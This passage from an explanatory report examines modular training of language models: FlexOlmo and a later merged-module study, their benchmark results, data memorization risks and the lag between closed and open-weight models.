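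| Model | Math | Code | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Math expert alone | 50.4 | 18.1 | 42.5 |
| Code expert alone | 6.0 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
| FlexOlmo | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Pooled data, same compute, half the data | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| Pooled data, twice the compute, all the data | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

Keeping the data apart therefore lowered the average score by about four points relative to a model trained on all the data with twice the compute, but did not lower it relative to a pooled model with equal compute. The loss was largest in code, where FlexOlmo was well behind both pooled models. FlexOlmo's score was measured after a short additional round of router training on public documents that resemble the private ones. Without that training, its average was 46.7. An owner who helps choose those documents reveals something about its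 own collection.

### Why one module is already useful

The math expert alone matches the combined model on math, and the code expert alone does better than the combined model on code. Anyone who obtains one of these experts gets nearly everything its owner's data added. Both were complete models that Shi and colleagues trained separately for comparison, but later work found the same pattern in modules built for merging. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained a math module that scored 55.8 on math when paired only with the base model and 56.2 in the merged model. Their code module scored 50.4 before merging and 49.9 afterward.

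If a designer splits a circuit between two stacked dies, neither half is useful without the other. A standard processor chiplet is more like an AI module because it can work in other products, but someone still has to supply its memory and connections. An AI module needs only the base model, which its owner must already have to train the module.

A developer can withhold some capability by withholding a module. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module from FlexOlmo, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little. This could keep a sensitive skill out of most copies of a model, provided the base model hadn't already learned it. Someone who lacked the module could train a replacement on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the base model needed, but they would need similar data, so the protection depends mainly on how rare the data is.

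The weights can also reveal some of the data. Shi and colleagues gave their models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the math collection and checked whether any of ten attempts closely reproduced the next part. The separate math expert did so for 1.6 percent of the documents, the combined model for 0.7 percent, and a model that had never seen the collection for 0.1 percent. The researchers chose math because it was the smallest collection and the expert had trained on it three times, which makes memorization more likely.

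The organizer receives each module separately and can study it before merging, so the lower figure for the combined model may not apply to the organizer. A different attack might also extract more. For sensitive records, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much the model can reveal about any one example.

### Dividing the training recipe

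In FlexOlmo, data owners keep their data separate but all follow the same training procedure. Morrison and colleagues gave each domain its own procedure. Their math and code modules went through three stages: more training on specialized text, fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a computer can check. The modules for using software tools and for safety needed only fine-tuning. Different teams could do this work on different hardware and at different times, and the math team wouldn't need to know how the code team designed its reinforcement learning.

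The merged model averaged 49.1 across seven categories, compared with 50.5 for a model retrained on everything together. It scored slightly higher on math and about four points higher on safety, but almost ten points lower on code. Separate training avoided a common problem in which training on math and code erodes what a model learned earlier about safety.

In joint training, someone also has to balance the data from all the domains, so teams have a reason to share what they know. Modular training would remove some of these exchanges, such as Dr. Chen's request in RAND's example.

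But the teams all still need the base model's weights, so a leak from any team exposes the base. They also have to use the same architecture and agree on which shared layers to change at each stage. When Morrison and colleagues kept those layers fixed throughout, as FlexOlmo does, performance dropped significantly. When they instead trained ordinary models separately on specialized text and averaged their weights, the merged model's average score was only 6.5.

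To merge the modules, Morrison and colleagues averaged the shared layers and trained the router on about 5 percent of the fine-tuning data, drawn from every domain. Whoever joins the parts, whether a packaging plant or the team that assembles a model, must hold or control the whole. That team could still know nothing about the methods behind each module beyond what it could infer from the weights and the sample data.

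Modular training therefore works best for dividing the specialized parts of a recipe. It doesn't divide the methods for training the base model, which probably include many of the techniques that save computing power. To protect those methods, a laboratory would have to restrict what its own staff know, as the RAND researchers proposed. Limits on data transfer, such as Anthropic's, protect large files of weights but would do little to keep a short idea secret.

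### How long a secret recipe might last

One rough indication is how quickly other developers catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average difference on its index of overall capability was 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate of its put the lag at three months and 7 points.

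Secrecy may account for less than four months of the closed laboratories' lead, because they may also have more computing power, better data and more engineers. Those advantages would keep them ahead even if they published everything. The figures show roughly how long the advantage from secrecy lasts only if the laboratories have no other advantage.

Other factors make the lag look shorter than it would be with perfect secrecy. Open developers can train their models on a closed model's answers, which passes on capability without revealing how that model was trained. They can also hire people who know the methods, rediscover the methods independently, or tune their models to do well on public tests. Closed developers may use a new method internally for months before releasing a model that benefits from it, and the index can't measure a model until outsiders have tested it.

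A competitor that matches a developer's performance hasn't necessarily learned the developer's secret method, either. It might reach the same score with a less efficient method and more computing power, while the original stays confidential and continues to save its owner money.

The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly. A specialized recipe could therefore give its owner a longer lead than the four-month average suggests, although these figures don't isolate the effect of secrecy any better than the average does.
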